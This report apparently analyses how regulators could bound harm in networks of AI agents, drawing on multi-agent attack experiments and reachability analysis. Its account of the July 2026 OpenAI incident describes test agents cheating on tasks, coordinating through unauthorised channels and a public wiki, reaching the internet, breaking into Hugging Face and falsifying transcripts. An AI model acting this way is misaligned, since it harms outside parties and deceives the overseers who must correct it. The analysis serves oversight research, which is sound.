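A worst-case bound assumes that harm crosses every connection that could carry it. Experiments show how often harm does cross, and so how far the bound is likely to exceed the actual harm. They could also supply the crossing probabilities that percolation models need. But experimenters usually decide in advance which agents can contact each other, so their results can't show whether a list of connections is complete. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is better evidence on that point.

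### One compromised agent among seven

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, built a simulated finance assistant from seven agents, including a risk assessor, a fraud detector and a portfolio manager. A router decided which agents handled each request, and a decision engine then approved or rejected it, rejecting it automatically if a required check raised an objection. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

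The researchers ran each request twice from the same data, once normally and once under attack. They scored how much each agent's output differed between the two runs by averaging the result of a fixed formula and the judgments of two AI models. Harm amplification is the total score for all the agents divided by the score for the attacked agents alone. If one attacked agent scores 0.2 and the others add up to 0.6, the amplification is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4.

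They tried four kinds of attack, each in three scenarios of 100 requests, half of them designed to trigger the attack. These are the averages with no defence in place:

| Attack | Success rate | Harm at attacked agents | Total harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several agents colluding | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Corrupted shared information | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
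| Delayed or recurring attack | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

A single compromised agent changed the other agents' outputs by almost three times as much as its own. The effect depended on which agent was compromised. Attempts to make the risk assessor understate a risk succeeded 88% of the time, with an amplification of 4.6, while attacks using a false stock price succeeded 44% of the time, with an amplification of 3.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that later agents treat a risk rating as evidence of whether the whole request is legitimate.

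The ratio is a poor guide to danger, though, and a regulator would learn more from total harm and the attack success rate. The attack with the highest amplification did the least total harm, because attacking more agents moves harm into the ratio's denominator. Defences can distort the ratio too. IntegrityGuard, which compares each agent's finished work with its instructions and the data it retrieved, cut amplification from 3.4 to 1.5 in the stock-price scenario, but total harm stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell because the attacked agent's harm score more than doubled. IntegrityGuard did reduce successful attacks from 44% to 6%, but it also wrongly flagged 22% of harmless requests.

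Some of the measured spread may also be noise. The score counts changes in wording, and language models often phrase the same answer differently on a second run.

The experiment shows how much honest agents rely on another agent's false output. It doesn't measure how likely one agent is to compromise another, because the researchers programmed the attacked agents to misbehave. The tools and accounts were simulated, and Rahman and colleagues warn that other designs may amplify harm more or less.

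### Leaks without an attacker

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied harm that needs no attacker. During ordinary work, an agent allowed to know something confidential, such as a diagnosis, passes it to an agent that shouldn't have it. They ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law on Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, and arranged the agents in six ways. All but the smallest arrangement included agents that weren't in the original scenario. The last column shows how often at least one of these added agents received the confidential data without an attack.

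| Arrangement | Agents | Data reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| All connected to one another | 4 | 45.6% |
| All connected to one another | 7 | 44.1% |
| All connected to one another | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in every arrangement, even when the researchers added attackers. The arrangement therefore mattered mainly for who received the data. (They also report that data reached some unauthorised recipient in 84–86% of scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure.)

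The abstract describes a rise from 0% to 52.2%, the highest figure with attackers. The two-agent arrangement scores 0% by definition because it has no added agents. Comparing the three groups of seven, where the figure ranges from 35% to 50%, is more informative. Increasing the number of connected agents from four to ten made no clear difference. None of the added agents had permission to see confidential information, but a real company would probably have authorised some of them.

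Most of these leaks to added agents happened in messages. In longer conversations, protected data leaked in 26% of requests to confirm a detail, compared with less than 3% of turns of any other kind.

The software framework used to connect the agents affected leakage more than their arrangement did. With the arrangement held constant, leakage varied 150-fold between frameworks. This variation doesn't affect a worst-case bound, but it makes an estimate based on the arrangement alone almost useless.

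Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that checks whether each recipient may see the data. It cut the share of leaks that got through from 96.7% to about 29%, and let 94% of permitted disclosures pass. Blanket redaction stopped about as many leaks but let only 20.5% of permitted disclosures pass. The filter looks useful for everyday privacy, but it can't serve as a hard limit in a worst-case bound because it often fails to recognise confidential data.

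### How many harmful agents does it take?

In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which 100 to 2,000 agents exchange messages and trade for 30 days. Some agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at a higher price. The researchers count the market as collapsed if the harmful messages spread widely while prices become badly distorted or trading dries up.

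Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, then became likely over a narrow range. With 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of them were harmful, or about five agents. With 2,000, it took only 2.2%, but that is about 44 agents. The researchers fit this with a simple rule for a market of *N* agents:

critical share ∝ *N*^(−0.222), so critical number ∝ *N*^(0.778)

Doubling the market lowers the critical share by about 14% and raises the critical number by about 71%, so a regulator couldn't set a safe limit as a fixed number or percentage of harmful agents. Because the change is abrupt, a market that works well with 1% harmful agents might collapse at 3%.

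Zhang and colleagues then varied how the agents interact. Letting messages reach more agents lowered the critical share. Making agents follow their peers more closely had little effect on it, even though their decisions came to depend more on what others told them. In this market, limiting how many agents a message can reach would probably help more than making agents less reliant on their peers.

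A fault that made every agent on one model behave like these manipulators could also push the market past the threshold, even if that model had only a few per cent market share.

The percentages don't apply to real markets. Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoffs that define a collapse and say these cutoffs are not meant as regulatory thresholds. The effect of market size held for five other language models, but it also held when simple rules controlled the agents, so it may come mostly from the design of the simulated market. Zhang and colleagues also tested three other kinds of manipulation, of which two had a similar tipping point and one never caused a collapse.

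None of the three experiments closely resembles a network of agents run by many companies, because in each one a single research team controlled every agent and chose the possible connections. The results could be too pessimistic, since real deployments have people who may step in. But the first two experiments used fairly weak models, and more capable agents may find connections that nobody intended.

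### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured hacking skill, so OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards and put the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found one another and traded help through an unauthorized shared channel, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

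| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message in an unsanctioned channel |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the channel and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the channel, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI starts to replace it |
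| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up new channels and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
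| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to recognise the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and used AI to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. But the log didn't show whose agents were responsible, or even which model they ran on.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in the main channel. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in the channel for at least four hours before the attack started, more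 than 90% took part.

That very high rate of spread doesn't apply to agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the channel. Those that did were already breaking the rules of the test. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR suggests that this similarity may be why the agents understood each other's extremely terse messages. Agents from different companies might cooperate much less readily.

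A few agents had far more influence than the rest. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. The average number of links per agent would not show this concentration of influence.

### What the investigators could read

METR and Redwood had better access than most outsiders ever get. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the main channel and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Even so, they could only partly reconstruct what had happened:

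- They had six days on site, and OpenAI set the questions and the dates. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They saw almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI told them that switching to a new system on 6 July had erased the earlier channel, although its own report mentions preserving the old system's storage.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and most had small gaps. METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity in the channel.
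- Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.
- There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI for most of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR can't exclude the possibility that it misled them.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two statements may concern different logs or different periods, but an outside regulator could not easily determine whether they do.

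The terms of the review also drew criticism. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger points out that METR's access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. METR acknowledges that trying not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its findings.

### Why the logs didn't help in time

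OpenAI ran the agents, owned the test environment and held the records. Its staff came across the shared channel at least twice before the attack, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the communication between agents. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A company can evidently hold detailed logs without knowing what network its agents have formed. The network should have been much easier to see in this internal test by a single developer than in a deployment where other companies hold many of the records.

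OpenAI's later searches support this interpretation. It reviewed training records from before the attack, which nobody had previously checked for unauthorised communication, and found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during training. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one training run.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. Monitoring did alert the right people in June, but they let the test continue.

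The logs became much more useful once the two companies compared them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could identify the attack as OpenAI's from its own evidence alone. Bank regulators compare a lender's books with a borrower's for the same reason.

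An accurate permission record might have helped earlier. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but they could write to and read from a shared internal service, and they needed no security flaw to start leaving messages there. Under Parisel's test, that counts as a connection. Someone who had listed what the agents could actually do, rather than what OpenAI intended, could have spotted the possible channel before any agent used it.

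The route from there to Hugging Face is a harder problem for setting a bound. It depended partly on software flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so no permission record would have included it. Capable agents may also be able to break the software that enforces a hard limit, such as the payment agent's limit of 5,000 euros a day. The agents in this test were unusually good at hacking and had fewer safeguards than a commercial product, but a regulator would still need to ask how well each limit had withstood determined attempts to break it.

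### The wiki that OpenAI didn't mention

Agents also used a public website to swap tips on how to cheat in tests. In late August 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. About half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

The programmer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed them on 2 June and deleted them as spam. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. Activity suddenly stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly in early July. Nolan reports that it stopped after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers take this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, some people at OpenAI knew that its agents were coordinating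 on an outside website about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. A spokesperson told Reuters that the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in the Hugging Face report. OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish its own framework. Both points have some merit, but two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer. The European Commission had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when.

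In both incidents, someone other than OpenAI first told the public about the harm. Hugging Face had a security team, and anyone could search the wiki's pages. No outsider would have seen a similar channel on a private system. Two cases at one company can't show how often developers keep quiet, but they suggest that voluntary reports will be least complete where nobody else can check.

Volunteer researchers soon found more websites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). "We have no idea how much is out there," one researcher told Reuters. The man who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis said OpenAI hadn't contacted him.

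Fortune (2026) reports that agents apparently built by OpenAI posted messages and shared data on several of these websites without authorisation. Under Parisel's test, any two agents that can read and edit public web pages are connected, even if their owners have never heard of each other. A permission record that lists only web access would seem harmless, even though that access can connect the agent to others.

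## Which disclosures would narrow the reachable paths?

A worst-case bound on an agent network depends on which connections are possible. OpenAI knew which connections it had intended its agents to have, but those didn't include the shared service through which the agents found one another. A regulator would start out knowing even less, so it would have to assume that any agent may be able to influence any other until deployers disclose facts that rule out particular connections.

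### From untrusted text to a damaging action

The regulator can then look for reachable paths in four steps:

1. Mark every agent that reads material an outsider could have written, such as web pages or incoming email.
2. Mark every agent that can take a damaging action, such as paying money or deleting records.
3. Draw an arrow from each agent to every other agent, unless a disclosure rules that connection out.
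4. Follow the arrows outwards from the agents marked in step 1, and list every damaging action they lead to.

This is much easier than searching for the worst network of loans, because the arrows have no amounts and a computer needs to check each one only once.

Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, in *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks*, used the same idea to work out which computers in a company's network could exchange data. The links between routers, the devices that forward data, may have filters that block some kinds of traffic. Ignoring the routers' choice of route, the traffic that could ever get from *i* to *j* is at most

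*R*(*i*, *j*) = ⋃ₚ ⋂ₑ *F*(*e*)

where *p* runs over all the paths from *i* to *j*, *e* runs over the links in each path, and *F*(*e*) is the traffic that link *e* lets through. Data can use a path only if every link on it lets the data pass, and one open path is enough. Links between agents can have filters too. If a purchasing agent can send a payment agent only an order number and an amount, a planted sentence can't cross that link, although a false amount can.

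The search has to follow whole paths because an agent's own permissions understate what it can bring about. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can get other programs to do. If Alice may read a password file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it even though he lacks permission. *EAIR* (2026) tests AI agents in a similar situation, where an employee's assistant can search only a public directory but can question a specialist agent that can read full private records. A list of the assistant's own tools would not show this route to the records. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, likewise stress that the danger depends on what authority an attacker can reach as well as which agents.

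The diagram also needs to show when one agent influences another through the environment rather than by sending a message. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* introduces a notation for drawing agent systems, with different lines for passing on information or a task, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the environment. If one agent edits a page that another later reads, a list of contacts would leave out that influence.

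Software can already draw such diagrams for a single program. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads a program's source code and maps its agents, prompts, tools, shared memory and approval rules. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email if someone approves it. The tool can't predict whether the research agent will ever hand over work, so it includes every connection the code permits. It shows shared memory as a separate point, with an arrow from the agent that writes to it and another to the agent that reads it. According to *Agentproof* (2026), software can check properties of this kind exhaustively without running the agents, because the properties depend on the program's structure and not on what the model writes.

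### When is the answer exact?

The search is exact if each remaining connection may exist regardless of which others do. The regulator then can't exclude the network in which they all exist, and that network contains every path the search found. It is the worst network compatible with the disclosures, since an extra connection never makes an action harder to reach. Bank networks usually have no such obvious worst case, because money a bank lends to one borrower can't also be lent to another.

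The search overestimates the possible harm when some connections exclude others. Suppose a deployer reports that its agent can contact either a payment agent or a software agent, but not both, and doesn't say which. The search finds a path to each, so adding up the harm they could do counts both agents when only one can be reachable.

The search can even find a path that exists in no compatible network. Suppose an agent may read the web or instruct a payment agent in any one session, but not both, and its deployer wipes its memory between sessions. A sentence planted on a web page can't reach the payment agent through this agent, but a diagram that includes both connections shows a path from the web to the payment agent.

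More often, the search overstates the reachable paths because it treats every agent as willing to pass on anything it receives. Miller and Shapiro point out that analyses based only on permissions assume that all programs are hostile. Such an analysis can reliably rule out a path, but otherwise it can show only that the path may exist.

A regulator can rule out some of these possibilities by considering how particular components behave. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, formally defined the resulting bounds, and Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, explains how they fit together. A bound calculated from a description of a program's behaviour covers everything the program will eventually be able to affect. That bound lies within a wider one, which assumes the program may do anything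 the system's rules permit. The narrower bound holds only if the program behaves as described. Ordinary software can meet this condition, but a written instruction can't guarantee that a language model will.

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between who can send messages to whom, whose approval is enough to authorise an action, and who can ask a tool to carry it out. In tests where the approval was invalid, two models still requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials, but ordinary software guarding the tool blocked every request. A diagram showing only who can message whom would have marked the action as reachable.

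### An illustration with eight agents

The following network is invented. Eight companies each run one agent, and the agents have six permitted connections, which form two chains:

1 → 2 → 3 → 7

4 → 5 → 6 → 8

Agent 1 reads the open web, agent 7 can make payments, and agent 8 can change live software. The other agents don't read untrusted material and can't do serious damage directly. The regulator knows all this but not how the agents are connected. In fact, text planted on the web can reach the payment agent but not the software agent.

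| What the companies disclose | Payments (agent 7) | Live software (agent 8) | Quality of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message totals | Reachable | Reachable | Valid but loose |
| Heavy-traffic connections only | Reachable | Reachable | Valid but loose |
| All senders' permission records | Reachable | Not reachable | Exact |
| Logs from a month when 3 never contacted 7 | Seems unreachable | Seems unreachable | False |
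| Senders' records, but 3's company is silent | Reachable | Reachable | Valid but loose |
| Senders' records, but 5's company is silent | Reachable | Not reachable | Exact |
| 3's company is silent, but all other companies also list accepted senders | Reachable | Not reachable | Exact |
| The same, but 3 can write to an undeclared page that 4 reads | Reachable | Seems unreachable | False |

Eight agents have 56 possible connections, counting each direction separately. Message totals might show that agents 1 and 4 received nothing from other agents and that agents 7 and 8 sent nothing. Even if the regulator assumes these totals will stay at zero, 32 connections remain possible, including a direct one from agent 1 to agent 8.

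A list of the busiest connections is no better, because a connection missing from the list might carry a message that redirects a payment. By contrast, a loan too small to appear in a large-exposure report can do only limited damage.

The senders' permission records list which agents each agent may write to. They rule out 50 of the 56 connections, so the search from agent 1 finds only agents 2, 3 and 7. But the month's logs make the payments look safe, even though a single message from agent 3 could misdirect one. A regulator who relied on the logs would be worse off than one with no information, who would at least know that the payments might be in danger.

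If the company running agent 3 doesn't disclose its agent's contacts, the regulator has to assume that agent 3 can write to anyone, including agent 8. Similarly, to find the most traffic that could get through, Xie and colleagues assume that every router outside a company's control offers a route to every destination.

If the company running agent 5 is silent instead, nothing changes, because no path from the open web leads to agent 5. This holds only if the regulator knows what agent 5 reads and the records count replies as messages. If the company also withheld what agent 5 reads, agent 5 might read the web and pass planted text to agents 6 and 8. And if agent 5 can question agent 3, a planted sentence may come back in the answer even though agent 3 never starts a conversation with agent 5.

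### Asking the receivers as well

One agent can pass messages to another only if the first can send them and the second accepts them, so either agent's company can rule out the connection. Suppose the company running agent 3 discloses nothing, but every other company lists the senders its agent accepts, and ordinary software enforces the lists. Agent 8 accepts messages only from agent 6, agent 6 only from agent 5, agent 5 only from agent 4, and agent 4 from nobody. No message from agent 3 can reach agent 8, even through other agents, so the regulator can again rule out harm to the live software.

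The bound is much less fragile when both senders and receivers report contacts. With senders' records alone, agent 8 becomes reachable if any one of the companies running agents 1, 2, 3 and 7 doesn't report its agent's contacts. When receivers report too, that happens only if at least one of those four companies and at least one of the companies running agents 4, 5, 6 and 8 both fail to report.

The regulator can save more effort by starting with the agent that could do harm and working backward. To show that agent 8 is safe, it needs the lists of accepted senders for agents 8, 6, 5 and 4, and a statement of what those four agents read. It doesn't need disclosures from the other four companies, or to find every agent that reads the web. Full data on a few critical banks helps a bank regulator for a similar reason.

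However, all of these lists fail if the agents have a connection that nobody declared. Suppose agent 3 can write to a project wiki that agent 4 reads. Planted text can then go from agent 3 through the wiki to agent 4 and down the chain to agent 8, which puts live software in danger even though every company has listed its agent's direct contacts accurately. Companies therefore need to declare where their agents read and write, as well as which agents they contact.

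Blocking a single connection can give false comfort for the same reason. Yang and colleagues warn that a defence which blocks one step doesn't protect the final action if another route to it remains open. A regulator who asks for a connection to be removed should run the search again afterwards.

### How likely is a reachable path?

Suppose a planted sentence can pass from agent 1 to agent 2, then to agent 3, then to agent 7. If tests show that each step succeeds at most 30% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that one attempt reaches agent 7 by this path is at most 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

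This calculation requires the chance of crossing each link given that the sentence has already crossed the earlier ones. Testers may instead test each link separately and find that 30% of planted sentences cross each one. If all the agents share one weakness, the same 30% may cross every link, and the chance of crossing the whole path is then 30%. A regulator with just the separate results can conclude only that the chance of crossing the whole path is no higher than the lowest chance for any single link.

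Even if the 2.7% figure were accurate, the payments wouldn't be safe. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. With ten such paths, a single attempt could have up to a 27% chance of succeeding through at least one of them. Likelihoods are therefore more useful for deciding which paths to close first than for declaring a path harmless.

### Permission records set the bound, logs check it

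A log is enough to confirm that a connection exists, but not to rule one out. If agent 3 never contacts agent 7 in 10,000 independent sessions, a statistician could be 95% confident that it makes contact in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 sessions like those. That estimate may not hold during an attack, because an attacker will try to create a session unlike any of them.

Xie and colleagues give an example of what observation can miss. A company plans to add two backup links to its network. Its configuration files, which set out what each router may do, show that the new links would let some traffic leave an office against company policy, and that the filters would block important database traffic from using the backup route. Test messages sent through the working network would reveal neither problem, because the backup links carry nothing until a main link fails. Likewise, a permission record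 can reveal paths that a log misses because nothing has used them yet.

Logs are still necessary because permission records may be wrong. If a log shows agent 3 writing to agent 8 and neither company has declared the connection, the regulator knows which two companies to question. For this check, the regulator needs only a list of which agents and shared pages were in contact. It would need the text of their messages later if it had to find out what went wrong.

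*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a format that would make such checks easier. It combines a fixed record of what an agent can do with a running record of events, including what one agent passes to another. The paper demonstrates the format on OpenClaw, agent software that can read files, run tools, send email and communicate with other agents. Such records are rare even in research. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security and found that 20 recorded full traces of what the agents did, but only *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* gave an explicit graph of which events depended on which.

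Testers can also try to exploit the paths that the search finds. *AgentLens* (2026) looks for paths from outside entry points to sensitive operations, analyzes how an attacker might get past any safeguards along them, and uses the results to design test attacks. A successful attack confirms that a path can be exploited, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a better attacker might succeed.

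Permission records that software generates from code need checking too. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 real agent programs and checked 100 of the reported risks by hand. Of these, 73 were genuine. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool at the end was less dangerous than AgentFlow's report implied, for example because it could only read a database. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine of them. These misses are more serious for a worst-case bound than the false alarms. The misses came mainly from code that connected agents and tools in unusual ways, so a company shouldn't rely on an automatic scan alone.

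### What a useful record would contain

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a machine-readable record of an agent's tools, their permissions and side effects, its data sources, its shared memory, and how it delegates work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines a similar "bill of materials" for agents, but describes it as a concept and not yet an agreed standard. For the search itself, a regulator could manage with a shorter record that answers these questions:

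- What does the agent read, and can outsiders write any of it?
- Which agents can it write to, including in replies, and which shared places can it change?
- Which senders does it accept, and does ordinary software enforce the list?
- What damaging actions can it take, up to what hard limit, and with whose approval?
- Which model does it run on?

The model doesn't affect which paths exist, but it shows which agents might fail together.

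Not every company needs to answer all of these questions. Bank regulators set reporting thresholds by the size of the loan. For agents, a threshold based on how much harm an agent could do would be better than one based on traffic, the obvious equivalent of loan size. A regulator might require a full record from anyone whose agent can change live software, release large numbers of customer records, or pay out more than 10,000 euros a day without a person's approval. It would then ask about the agents that those agents take input from, and so on back up the chain.

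A severity threshold shouldn't exempt every agent that can't do much damage itself. Agents 2 and 3 in the illustration would both be exempt, yet they pass the planted text to the payment agent. A company could also run 1,000 payment agents that can each pay out 5,000 euros a day. Each is below the 10,000-euro threshold, but together they can pay out 5 million euros a day. Each company should therefore also report the total that all its agents can pay out.

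To match records from the two ends of a connection, the regulator needs a shared identifier for each agent, like the banks' legal entity identifier. But a company can copy an agent thousands of times in a day, so it may be more practical to give one identifier to a group of agents with the same permissions. The identifier also has to be hard for an unauthorized agent to use. If agent 3 gets agent 6's credentials, it can pose as agent 6, and agent 8's list of accepted senders no longer keeps agent 3 out.

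Mismatched reports are harder to interpret here than between banks, because both may be true. Agent 3's company could report that its agent may write to agent 8, while agent 8's company reports that its software rejects the messages. The regulator should keep the connection in the diagram until it has checked that agent 8's software rejects them.

### How often would companies have to update their records?

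An out-of-date record is dangerous only if an agent has gained permissions since the last update. If it has only lost permissions, the regulator's bound is too high but still valid. Companies could therefore report new permissions before they take effect and report removals later. *AgentRiskBOM* is designed to show what changed between versions, so a company's software could detect a new permission and block the release until someone reports it.

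Narrowing the reachable paths becomes harder if agents can pass their permissions on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent asked to summarise something shouldn't also inherit permission to change it. It finds that several early proposals would all narrow access at each handover and record the whole chain. But according to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), no widely deployed system completely solves this problem for agents that delegate to one another. Until one does, a record needs to list both the permissions an agent has and those it can pass on.

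Miller and Shapiro describe a rule that would make frequent updates less important. In the systems they study, a program can access something only if it created it, had access from the start, or received access from a program that already had it. Two groups with no connection between them can therefore never become connected. If agents followed this rule, the two chains in the illustration would stay separate however often the agents within each chain made new contacts. Agents that can look up strangers in a public directory or on the web don't follow it. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, ways of communicating that the system's designers never intended.

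Experiments offer little guidance on how quickly records go out of date. Yang and colleagues found that 42 of the 44 evaluations kept the same set of agents throughout, and the other two allowed only limited additions under one administrator.

### What if nearly everything is reachable?

The search may show that almost every damaging action is reachable, which would give a regulator little idea of where to start. If the regulator has only senders' records, one company that doesn't report is enough to make every agent reachable, provided it is on a path from the web. If each of 100 companies has a 1% chance of not reporting, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one doesn't.

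The results are more encouraging within single programs. AgentFlow found risky paths in only 238 of the 5,399 programs, or 4.4%. But it examined each program separately, so it didn't count the paths that connections between companies would add. It also missed some risks within the programs.

If agent 7 is reachable, the regulator can still limit the harm with a hard cap on its payments or a requirement for independent approval. Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of an approval rule by its authority cut, the smallest number of approvers an attacker would have to compromise. The cut is one if any single approver is enough, and two if the rule requires two out of three. If agent 1 can't influence any of the approvers, even indirectly, planted text may reach agent 7 but can't get a payment approved. The count overstates the rule's strength if approvers share credentials, or if they are agents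 on the same model. The software checks only that the right parties have approved a claim, not that the claim is true.

A diagram in which everything is reachable may also be accurate. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The command "cp" receives the names of two files, so it must be able to open any file its user could name. The command "cat" can do the same job with access to just the two files, which the system opens for it in advance. Many agents, like "cp", have more access than the job requires. For example, a company gives a payment agent access to a whole inbox so that it can find one invoice. If the company's software gave the agent only the supplier's number and the amount, the agent could still pay the bill, and people could no longer give it instructions by emailing the company.

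## Who holds the records of what deployed agents do?

A regulator needs permission records to bound the harm in an agent network, and logs to check those records. Developers often have no record of what their customers' agents did, though they seem the natural companies to ask because a few of them supply the most capable models.

### Following one purchase

Suppose the manufacturer in the parts purchase runs its purchasing agent on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which it accesses through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. The supplier's sales agent runs on an OpenAI model under a zero-retention contract, so OpenAI doesn't store the conversations. The payment company downloaded its agent's model and runs it on its own servers. After the theft, an investigator wants to know how the thief's account number got into the invoice.

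| Party | What it can see | What it normally keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the purchasing agent's model | Not the stored conversations, which stay with Amazon | No conversations |
| Amazon, the cloud reseller | Text going into and out of the model | 30 days of that text |
| OpenAI, developer of the sales agent's model | Text going into and out of the model, while it handles each request | No conversations |
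| Developer of the payment agent's model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each deployer | Everything its own agent receives and sends, including tool calls | Whatever it chooses to log |
| The other company in an exchange | Only the messages between the two agents | Whatever it chooses to log |
| Tool provider, such as the bank that moves the money | Requests to its own tool, and its replies | Ordinary business records, such as the payment |
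| The employee who ordered the parts | The request and the result | Usually an order confirmation |

The deployer can see the most of what an agent does because it runs the agent, but Chan and colleagues note that it may choose not to collect this information.

Even a developer that stores every conversation sees only part of what an agent does. A model can only write a request to pay an invoice; the deployer's software makes the payment. The developer learns whether the payment went through only if that software reports the result back to the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when Claude operates a computer, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's systems. A message from the sales agent reaches the purchasing agent's model as ordinary text, so Amazon's copy may not reliably show who sent it.

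### How long developers keep conversations

Most deployers use a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered these terms:

| How the customer uses the model | Who stores the conversations | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | OpenAI | Usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Only the customer, if it wants to | Customer's choice |
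| OpenAI's API for agents | OpenAI | Agent data until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Only the customer, if it wants to | Customer's choice |
| Anthropic's API, most capable models | Anthropic | 30 days |
| The same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform | Amazon or Google | 30 days |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them |

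There are exceptions. For example, both companies may keep material longer if the law requires it, and Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them.

Keeping conversations for 30 days may be too short for an investigation. If the real supplier gives the manufacturer 60 days to pay, the supplier may not ask about the missing money until a month after Amazon has deleted the conversations. In the Hugging Face case, 69 days passed between the first message in the agents' unauthorised channel and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible.

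### Why the records are moving to customers

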